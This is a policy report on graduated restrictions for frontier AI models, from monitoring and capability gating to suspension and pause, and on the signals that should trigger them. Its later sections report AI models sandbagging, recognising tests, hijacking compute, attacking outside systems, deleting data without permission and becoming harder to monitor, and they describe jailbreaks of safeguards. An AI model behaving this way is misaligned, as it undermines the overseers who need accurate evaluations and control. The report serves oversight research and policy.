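# Graduated regulatory responses for frontier AI, between full deployment and a complete pause

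## The measures that lie between full deployment and a complete pause

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. People use such models to write software, analyse documents and do research, and some of the same abilities could help an attacker break into a power company's network or design a pathogen. When a model looks dangerous, the two responses that get most of the attention are letting everybody use it anyway and stopping the development of such models. Graduated responses lie between these two. Each places a specific restriction on a model, its users or its developer, and whoever is in charge adds or removes restrictions as evidence comes in.

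A frontier model goes through three stages. In training, the developer uses large amounts of data and computing power to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In internal deployment, the company that built the model uses it, for instance to write its own code. In external deployment, customers or the public use it. A model can be dangerous well before it reaches the public. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a guide from a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer should not deploy such a model, even to its own staff, unless it can reliably prevent the model from giving that help. If it cannot protect the weights from theft, it should secure them as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security improves.

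### What a developer can still change after release

Nearly every measure short of a complete pause depends on the developer keeping control of the model after release. Developers of closed models do this by keeping the weights on servers they control. Customers never hold a copy and instead send requests through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer can watch how people use the model, lock out those who break the rules, limit how many queries each user sends, change the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

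Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and alter them, and no one can recall the copies. Shevlane saw two separate problems here. People who share information cannot later revoke it, which matters because nobody forecasts the effects of a new technology well. Recipients can also pass the information on, so sharing weights with a trusted few does not guarantee who ends up with them.

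Altering an open model is also cheap. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the published model therefore reveals little about the versions other people make from it. Hosted models have a similar weakness if the host lets customers retrain them through an API, but the host can notice the attempt and cut the customer off.

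Open weights let people run models privately on their own machines, adapt them to neglected languages, audit them independently, and depend less on a handful of companies. Toh and Jain want to keep those benefits for less capable models and object only to releasing the weights of frontier models.

Publishing a model leaves only limited control over its use. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, call the restrictions they propose "largely unenforceable" for open models. They add that running any model at scale takes large computing clusters, and that the cloud companies that own most of them could help detect and shut down a harmful deployment. This could stop someone who rents thousands of chips, but not someone who runs a modest model on their own machine.

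### Where the idea of partial release came from

The modern practice of staged release began with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in four sizes over nine months. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, came out immediately, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and finally the full 1.5 billion. OpenAI feared that the model would be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse, and wanted time to study each size before releasing the next. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that they had monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse but almost no action, though they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. Students elsewhere had meanwhile replicated the model, and one group published its version,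 so the delay could do little more than give OpenAI time.

Shevlane later argued that GPT-2 was not a case of controlled access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it. GPT-3 was the better precedent. OpenAI offered it to approved users through an API, allowing some uses, forbidding others and judging the rest case by case. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the options in six steps: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman also reported that Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

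All of this concerned release. The argument about stopping development came to a head in March 2023, when Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. Even this pause was partial. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research would continue and existing products would stay on the market.

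Six months later METR proposed a conditional version. In a responsible scaling policy, a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities its protections can handle, and commits to stop deploying or scaling up if a model exceeds them. METR hoped this would suit both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, since development would halt only where tests found danger. It conceded that the tests might not be good enough, and it edited its text a month after publication because readers worried that the text seemed to offer conditional pauses as a substitute for regulation or for a reliable global pause. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, with four "AI Safety Levels", according to AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the general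 name "if-then commitments" for promises of this kind: if a model has a stated capability, then stated protections must be in place.

### A ladder of seven levels

The table lists familiar measures in a working order devised for this report, with higher levels being more restrictive. No regulator or company uses exactly this list.

| Level | What it restricts | Who can impose it | How fast it works | How reversible it is | Who bears the cost |
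|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Full deployment with ordinary safeguards | Only uses that the terms of service forbid or standard filters catch | Developer | In force from release | A host can move to any higher level; a publisher of open weights cannot | Victims of whatever misuse gets through |
| 1. Heightened monitoring | No use outright, but software and staff inspect more of what users and the model do, and can interrupt | Developer; government by order | Hours, if the developer already keeps logs | Fully | Users, in privacy; the developer, in staff time and false alarms |
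| 2. Capability gating | Chosen abilities, such as detailed virology or the use of outside tools, for some or all users | Developer; government by order | Hours for a filter, weeks or longer for retraining | Easy for a filter, slow for retraining | People with a legitimate need for the blocked ability |
| 3. Usage caps | Volume: prompts per hour, number of users, computing power for a given purpose | Developer; cloud company; government by order | Minutes to hours | Fully | Heavy users and businesses built on the model |
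| 4. Restricted access | Everyone outside a vetted list | Developer; government by order | Hours with a list ready, weeks without one | Easy technically, though excluded customers may have left | Unvetted users, above all small firms and independent researchers |
| 5. Suspension | All use of one model, or one training run | Developer; cloud company; government by order | Minutes to hours | Good while the weights exist, nil once someone destroys them | Everyone who relies on the model; the developer, in revenue |
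| 6. Complete pause | Development of more capable frontier models across a company, a country or the world | A company for itself; governments for everyone else | Days inside one company, months or years between countries | Simple for one company, a matter for negotiation between countries | All developers, and people whom newer models would have helped |

The times are rough estimates for a hosted model whose developer has prepared, and they depend mostly on that preparation. A company with no list of vetted customers cannot move to level 4 in an afternoon, and one whose contracts promise uninterrupted service may delay moving to level 5 while its lawyers review them.

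Commercial dependence also makes a deployment harder to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and that Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. Hardly anyone depended on either. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses have built into their products is a much harder decision, and it gets harder the longer the model stays in service.

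Level 0 has an entry in the cost column because doing nothing also has costs. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) observes that developers pay first for preventive rules and usually pass the expense on to consumers, whereas when the response comes after the fact, victims bear the costs first and must then seek compensation through a slow and uncertain legal process. A comparison that counts only lost revenue and inconvenience will favour the lower levels because it omits victims' losses.

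Staged rollout moves a model down the ladder over time, so it has no level of its own. A developer starts with a small vetted group at level 4 and admits wider groups after checking the results at each stage, moving towards level 0. One model can be at two levels at once, because internal and external deployment are separate. A company may suspend a model for the public while its own engineers keep using it under light monitoring. METR's bioweapons example illustrates why this may be unsafe. Any decision to place a model at a level should therefore name the users it covers.

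### Why the order is only rough

Restrictions on a hosted model can separately limit who may use it, what it will do for them, and how much they may use it. Levels 2, 3 and 4 each restrict one of these. Ranking them as steps assumes that a typical usage cap is more restrictive than a typical block on some ability, and that a typical vetting scheme is more restrictive than either. This is often true, but a cap of ten prompts a day would ruin a business that a ban on virology questions would not affect, and a vetting scheme that admits anyone with a passport is less restrictive than a filter that refuses all biology questions.

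Different measures can sometimes achieve the same goal. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its language model to make medical diagnoses. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which would change what the model can do for every user. Or it could vet customers and turn away those who want the model for diagnosis. Vetting leaves the model intact for other users, such as a novelist who needs a plausible illness, but the developer has to ask every customer how they plan to use it.

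In practice, responses usually combine several measures. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of prompts its customers may send per hour. Users discover that the higher limit makes autonomous agents practical, and a political group uses such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already listed as safety-critical, such as emergency services. This response combines level 3 for most users with level 0 for a few, and it requires the same kind of list as level 4. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest letting outside auditors retrain a model and use its full range of capabilities while ordinary customers can do neither, or limiting a model's autonomy only in high-stakes applications.

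A level number is useful as shorthand for overall severity and for deciding who must approve a change, but an order to restrict a model has to state all three settings.

### Two published schemes

*Deployment corrections* is a plan for emergencies. O'Brien, Ee and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, start from the likelihood that testing before release will miss things: users find new ways to extend a model, attackers find new tricks, and a deceptive model might behave well only while it detects a test. Developers therefore need to be able to restrict a model already in use. The authors sort the available restrictions into five kinds:

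- restrictions on users, by blocking named people or groups or by admitting only listed ones;
- limits on frequency, such as caps on prompts, users or the number of applications built on the model;
- restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering outputs, shortening the text the model can take in at once, or ending customers' ability to retrain it;
- restrictions on use cases, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on connection to outside tools;
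- shutdown, which runs from withdrawing the model from the market to destroying it.

These correspond to levels 4, 3, 2, a mixture of 2 and 4, and 5. Monitoring is not one of the five because the paper treats it as a stage of the work. The paper's process, adapted from cybersecurity, has four stages. In preparation, the developer imagines specific threats, sets triggers, decides who has authority to act, and agrees on fallback systems with customers who cannot tolerate an interruption. In monitoring, a team on duty around the clock receives alerts. In execution, the developer contains the incident and then fixes its cause. In recovery, it tests the repair, restores service and works out why nobody foresaw the problem. The paper recommends a low threshold for gentle responses such as output filtering and a high one for severe responses such as shutdown, so that false alarms cause little disruption.

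Another invented case follows the process through a single night. At 1 a.m., about 15% of a model's answers stop matching the questions. One copy of the model, which a user has told to develop a universal antiviral, is hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power. Once more than 3% of answers draw complaints, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a small list of essential users, but the trouble continues for those users. By 5 a.m. the duty team has concluded that someone is tampering with the requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down on their own authority. On the ladder, the model has gone from level 0 to level 4 to level 5 in about four hours. The team learns only afterwards that the model itself was responsible. The cases are illustrations written in 2023, so they test whether the plan is coherent but provide no evidence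 that it works.

Toh and Jain wrote for a regulator, and their scheme is a standing classification of AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1, for learning, holds models of deliberately limited ability that anyone may download or use anonymously. Tier 2, for exploration, serves researchers and businesses, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 holds frontier systems, which only vetted organisations may use, with full logging and no public weights. On the ladder, Tier 1 is level 0, Tier 3 is level 4 with the monitoring of level 1 added, and Tier 2 covers the range between them. The operator of a controlled system keeps certain powers, including suspension. The closest thing to level 6 is a separate capability ceiling, above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

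Four axes determine the tier. Capability comes from the computing power used in training, from general benchmarks and, above all, from tests for dangerous abilities. Autonomy runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. Domain consequence reflects where people use the system, with defence, aviation, infrastructure and financial markets near the top. The last axis combines the system's declared purpose with the safety that the developer has demonstrated. Each axis points to a tier, and the highest one decides:

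T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A developer therefore cannot offset high autonomy with modest benchmark scores, or get a frontier model into Tier 1 by calling it an educational tool. Where evidence of safety is missing, the regulator may place the system one tier higher until the developer supplies it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who is best able to meet it.

Under this rule, errors tend to put systems in too high a tier. If each of the four axes has an independent 10% chance of overstating the tier, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. An axis that understates the danger matters less, because another axis may still put the system in the right tier. This bias is sensible for a system that could help cause a pandemic but burdensome for ordinary software. Read literally, the criteria put any system offered for operational use in aviation or financial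 markets into Tier 3, however weak it is. A small model that sorts maintenance reports for an airline would face the conditions meant for frontier systems. The fourth axis also combines purpose with evidence of safety, although a riskier purpose should narrow access and better evidence should widen it. A regulator who adopted the scheme would do well to score the two separately.

Toh and Jain also give a more general rule for how wide access may be. Let X stand for the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone). The permitted breadth is the largest X at which expected harm stays within the regulator's tolerance:

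B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max}

The expected harm R depends on capability C, autonomy A, domain D and the strength of control K. Control weakens as access widens and strengthens with demonstrated safety S. The formula expresses the reasoning behind any graduated response, which is to use the least restriction that keeps risk tolerable. It contains no numbers, and nobody can yet measure R for a frontier model with much confidence.

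The two schemes complement each other more than they compete. A regulator could use tiers to decide where a model starts, and the developer could use deployment corrections if something goes wrong afterwards. They differ most over who decides. O'Brien and colleagues leave the decision mainly with the company that runs the model, which can act within minutes but loses money by doing so. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies tiers, which has no sales to protect but is unlikely to be available around the clock.

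### When to skip levels

Moving up one level at a time helps find the least burdensome measure that works. But it takes time, and it assumes that the damage will be tolerable while people learn that a measure has failed. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is more valuable when harm is hard to reverse, and may be essential when harm arrives too fast for a remedy. The same reasoning applies to graduated measures. If a model has begun giving out workable instructions for making a pathogen, a week of heightened monitoring would mostly record the disclosures without stopping them.

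Before choosing a level, a response team should also ask whether the attacker could get around it. If so, the level is worth skipping. O'Brien and colleagues describe a company whose filters fail because attackers are using a leaked rival model to write prompts that get past them. The company considers restricting access to trusted customers and its own testers, but the leaked model is good enough at hacking to break into the trusted customers' accounts, so the company withdraws its own model entirely.

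Another reason to choose shutdown over an intermediate measure is not knowing the cause of an incident. In the case of the hijacked requests, the team leader did not know whether an outsider or the model was responsible. Unlike shutdown, every intermediate measure depended on guessing which it was.

If thieves are likely to steal a model's weights, restricting customers does nothing about the main risk, and METR's advice is to go straight to better security and a halt to training more models of that kind. Publishing the weights moves a model straight to level 0 and can't be reversed, so developers have to gather any evidence that a staged rollout would have provided before they upload them.

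Skipping levels on the way up can also harm people. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could cost lives in some industries, and the danger grows as hospitals and utilities come to rely on these models. They recommend arranging fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and warning safety-critical customers first. A developer that has done this can justify jumping to level 5 on weaker evidence than one that has not.

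## Choosing the signals that should trigger a response

Moving a model between levels requires evidence that it has become more or less dangerous. A signal is an observable fact about a model or its use that helps show how dangerous it is, and a trigger is a rule that moves the model to another level when a signal reaches a set value. The earliest signals tend to be the least informative. Before training starts, a developer knows how much computing power a model will use but not what it will be able to do. If a finished model breaks into a computer system, there is little doubt about its abilities, but someone has already been harmed.

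### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments takes about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold for extra duties under the EU's AI Act. No other signal lets a regulator act before the model exists, and the developer needs the figure anyway to budget for the run.

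Compute is a poor measure of danger, though, and it gets worse over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustrative year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold. At that rate of efficiency growth, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after, so a fixed threshold would miss it. Lowering the threshold every year would fix this, but it would also bring in more developers, including smaller ones.

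Training compute also doesn't reflect what the developer does after training. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so their training compute is essentially the same. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners. Fable's release is level 2 on the ladder and Mythos's is level 4. High compute is a good reason to require testing and start heightened monitoring (level 1), but a weak reason to restrict access.

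### General capability indices

An index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, and a sudden jump in that number is a useful warning. A developer can compute an index during training, as soon as the model can complete the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses one example, the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the safety report for OpenAI's November models.

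An index that averages scores across capabilities can hide a sharp rise in one of them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the score on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what software does without its source code, rose from 68.7% to 99.2% between the two models. It also reports that the score on a test of predicting how well variants of a viral shell would assemble barely changed, from 0.529 to 0.528. An average of the two would show moderate progress and hide the jump in hacking ability. Toh and Jain's rule of going by the highest axis avoids this. An index can justify ordering specific tests and monitoring more closely until the results arrive, but not much else.

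### Tests for dangerous capabilities

These tests measure the worrying ability more directly, on a finished or nearly finished model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, the model it was about to release. Critical is OpenAI's top rating, roughly for a model that can attack many well-protected systems without human help. The company confirmed the rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later. The first warning came weeks before the release, which was long enough to prepare restrictions.

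Much of the evidence came from automated tests. On ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and has to turn them into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test built from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and found two previously unknown flaws.

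Four other suites allow a direct comparison. OpenAI ran the first two, and Irregular, an outside security laboratory, ran the others.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Reverse-engineer 262 programs, best of four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that used to contain models | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
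| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI's specialists also tested Astra's ability to attack a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. They supplied a goal, source code, standard tools and up to 64 subagents, and barred themselves from offering ideas. Astra developed a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The specialists then noticed that the build lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked for an attack on that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra developed a working attack within 12 hours that raised its privileges.

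In Irregular's tests, Astra found unknown flaws affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The two teams may have defined "hardened" differently, or OpenAI's longer runs may explain why its results differed. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and one browser and one operating system are weak evidence that the model meets it. Acting on the rating was still sensible, because the alternative was to release the model and learn from real attacks how many systems it could compromise.

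A Critical score describes what the model can do with few restrictions, so it does not by itself warrant suspension. With its public safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a demonstration attack, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92%. If those safeguards hold, capability gating for the public (level 2) and restricted access to the full ability (level 4) are a proportionate response.

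Biology tests are a less direct measure of the harm they are meant to indicate. On a virology troubleshooting test, Astra scored 55.78%, above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, which is roughly the cutoff for the top fifth of experts. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63.33% of the questions correctly, below the threshold of 80%, but its score rises to 90% if refusals count as correct. OpenAI uses the higher figure because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer.

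Such scores do not by themselves show whether a model would help someone in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet. The rest also had the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers (smaller systems that block dangerous requests) switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

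The AI group did get further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion, and its models are now well over a year old, so it cannot rule out a risk from today's models. But it shows that a model can beat experts at answering questions about laboratory work without making a novice much better at doing it. The gap between test scores and practical ability is smaller in hacking tests, since the model can carry out the attack itself and the code either runs or fails.

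Trials like this are too slow to serve as triggers. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. Such trials are better for calibrating the quick tests. Until someone has done that for current models, a high biology score supports blocking detailed help with dangerous organisms (level 2), which would not affect most users. Restricting the whole model should require more evidence, such as signs that the block is failing.

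Ratings also go out of date quickly. In September Astra fixed 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which left it below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High eleven weeks later, on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests used for a rating separately from "additional informational assessments". A regulator should require that separation before testing starts. Otherwise, a developer could decide afterwards that tests with alarming results were only informational.

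### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested

Models can deliberately score badly on tests, which is called sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra and its predecessor to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both. The company concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. The test shows only that the models can sandbag when instructed. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the institute had no evidence of models doing this spontaneously. AISI's report dates from December 2025, several model generations ago.

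Evaluators try to make underperformance harder by varying the prompts and tools and by testing versions of the model that have not learned to refuse. AISI has compared ten detection methods in an auditing game, where the testers do not know which models are underperforming. OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound on ability. A high score is stronger evidence than a low one, because a model can fail on purpose but can't fake a working attack on a browser. A score above the threshold should therefore move a model up at once, but a score below it should never be the only reason to move one down.

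A related problem is test awareness, where a model recognises an evaluation and may behave differently because of it. Before Astra's release, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in a simulated workplace. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception, found test awareness in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning effort. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way.

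One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. OpenAI built its simulation from real tasks, then showed another model the real and simulated versions side by side. That model mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Another remedy is to discard the cases in which a model mentions a test. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than its predecessor overall, and about 57% fewer once OpenAI removed those cases, so the improvement did not depend on them. But this method misses cases in which a model recognises a test without writing that down.

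Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outsiders' software in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, sometimes correctly. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only what it knows to be simulated. AISI has not established whether that is the case, and it noted that before real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated.

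### Safeguards under attack

A dangerous ability poses less risk if safeguards keep people from using it, so the strength of those safeguards is a separate signal. The usual test is to pay people, or set other models, to find jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. Testers then report how often attacks fail or how long it takes to find one that works. In December 2025, the UK government announced that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

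A high refusal rate can be falsely reassuring, because attackers can try again. Without the classifiers that surround it in public use, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers stop many of them, but a single-attempt rate is still a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

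A jailbreak is also only as serious as the ability it releases. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got round Fable's safeguards. Fable had identified several software flaws and written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models can repeat the tests. In Anthropic's terms this was a minor jailbreak, which gets the model to answer probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak releases one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak releases a whole class of them.

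Anthropic responded by proposing four criteria for scoring jailbreaks, and it is developing the criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. To see how they work, suppose a researcher gets a model to write working attacks on one brand of hospital infusion pump. Weaker models cannot write these attacks. The jailbreak takes an expert about thirty tries, and the researcher tells only the developer. Three days later, someone else posts a script that works in one try.

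| Criterion | A high score means | First day | After the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user gets far more than existing tools offer | High | High |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Low | Low |
| Ease of weaponization | Little effort or skill turns it into an attack | Low | High |
| Discoverability | Anyone can obtain the technique | Low | High |

Anthropic has not published a formula for combining the scores, and averaging them would be a mistake. On the first day, three low scores would dilute the one that shows a real danger to patients, and two of the three changed within a few days. It makes more sense to let the first two criteria decide how strong the response must be and the other two decide how soon it must come. On the first day, the developer should watch for similar requests (level 1) while it trains a classifier. After the post,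 it should block all work on attacking medical devices for unvetted users (level 2) within hours. A universal jailbreak of a model with Critical hacking ability would justify restricted access or suspension.

### Incidents and unauthorised behaviour

Regulators can use incidents as signals without a theory connecting them to harm. AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because its staff had misconfigured it. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks.

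Smaller events are harder to interpret. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, Astra received 34 flags (0.063% of tasks) for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags, so a trigger should use the rate of flags rather than the number, which would mostly reflect how much the model is used. It should also compare results from the same detector, because a company that improves its monitoring will find more incidents in an unchanged model and could be penalised for the improvement. AISI treats its counts of cheating as a lower bound because its monitor misses some cases.

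A modest rise in the rate justifies closer monitoring or removing the permissions that the model has misused. One confirmed case of a model breaking into outside systems is enough to justify suspending the model, or the training run that produced it, until someone understands the cause.

### How far people can still follow a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can read this text to look for an intention to misbehave, an opportunity that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls valuable but fragile. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the broader term, monitorability, as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

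Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI reported in September that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded in November that the trend will continue as models become more intelligent. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties AISI tracks are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. But the most worrying results for Astra came from tests in which researchers told it to avoid detection, and monitors that see a model's actions can still catch many destructive ones.

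A fall in monitorability weakens the other evidence about a model's safety, even though it does not make the model more dangerous. OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly by its better behaviour, including the 53% drop in serious flags, which it produced by judging the model's chain of thought. If the chain of thought has become less revealing, that may explain some of the drop. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would bypass a refused permission or attack a decoy system, and it did neither. These tests are sounder evidence because they count actions.

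Developers can measure this signal before release. A clear fall should lead to closer checks on the model's actions and less autonomy for it inside the company, where it could most affect its own successors. OpenAI has promised not to accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate good behaviour, but in Astra's system card it did not give the figure that a trigger needs.

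### The pace of progress

The last signal is the pace of AI progress across the whole field. If AI begins to speed up AI research, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test for them. Anthropic would consider this threshold met if it saw or expected "double the rate of progress" and could plausibly attribute much of the change to automated research. It compares progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, measured over at least three model generations. The historical rate is fixed so that acceleration in one year doesn't raise that baseline for the next.

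Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of progress in one. In the illustrative year above, compute and efficiency each grow threefold, so "effective" scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means growing 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold. If compute still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

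The test is slow to detect a doubling in the rate of progress. After three months, normal progress would be a factor of about 1.7 and doubled progress a factor of 3, so an error of a factor of 1.7 in estimating effective scale would hide the difference completely. After a year the two differ by a factor of nine, which is hard to miss, but by then the field has gained an extra year of progress. Anthropic allows for this by counting expected as well as observed acceleration, and suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. The cause of an acceleration is also hard to identify, since a company that has just bought many more chips will speed up too. A suspected acceleration is enough to justify logging how much computing power goes to automated research, but capping that power or pausing requires evidence about the cause.

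### Matching signals to levels

O'Brien and colleagues advise setting a low threshold for gentle responses and a high one for severe responses. One way to follow this advice is to require a second signal before a severe response. If two independent signals each raise a false alarm 10% of the time, both do so only 1% of the time. But if each detects 80% of real dangers, both detect only 64%, so gentler responses should require only one signal. These figures assume that the signals are independent, which two hacking benchmarks are not if the model saw the answers to both in training. The pairings below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and no signal is enough on its own for a complete pause.

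| Signal | Earliest availability | Enough alone for | Needs a second signal for | Useful second signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Level 1 and a duty to test | Levels 2 to 6 | Dangerous-capability tests |
| General capability index | During training | Level 1 and a duty to test | Levels 2 to 6 | Dangerous-capability tests |
| High score on hacking tests | Late in training | Levels 1, 2 and 4 | Levels 3, 5 and 6 | Safeguards that fail under attack, or poor protection of the weights |
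| High score on biology tests | Late in training | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 to 6 | Laboratory trials, or a failing block |
| Jailbreak | Before release, then continuously | Level 1, and level 2 for the affected requests | Levels 3 to 6 | Proof that the released ability exceeds existing tools |
| Higher rate of minor unauthorised acts | Internal deployment | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 to 6 | The same rise under an unchanged monitor |
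| Confirmed serious incident | After the event | Levels 1 to 5 | Level 6 | The same fault in other developers' models |
| Loss of monitorability | Before release | Level 1, and level 2 for autonomous work | Levels 3 to 6 | Hacking ability, or any serious incident |
| Doubled pace of progress | Months to a year after it begins | Level 1 for automated research | Levels 3 and 6 | Evidence that automation is the cause |

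## Setting the thresholds

A trigger needs a number as well as a signal. Choosing the number means deciding how much risk to accept in return for wider use of a model, and developers and regulators often make that decision without stating it.

### Capability and risk

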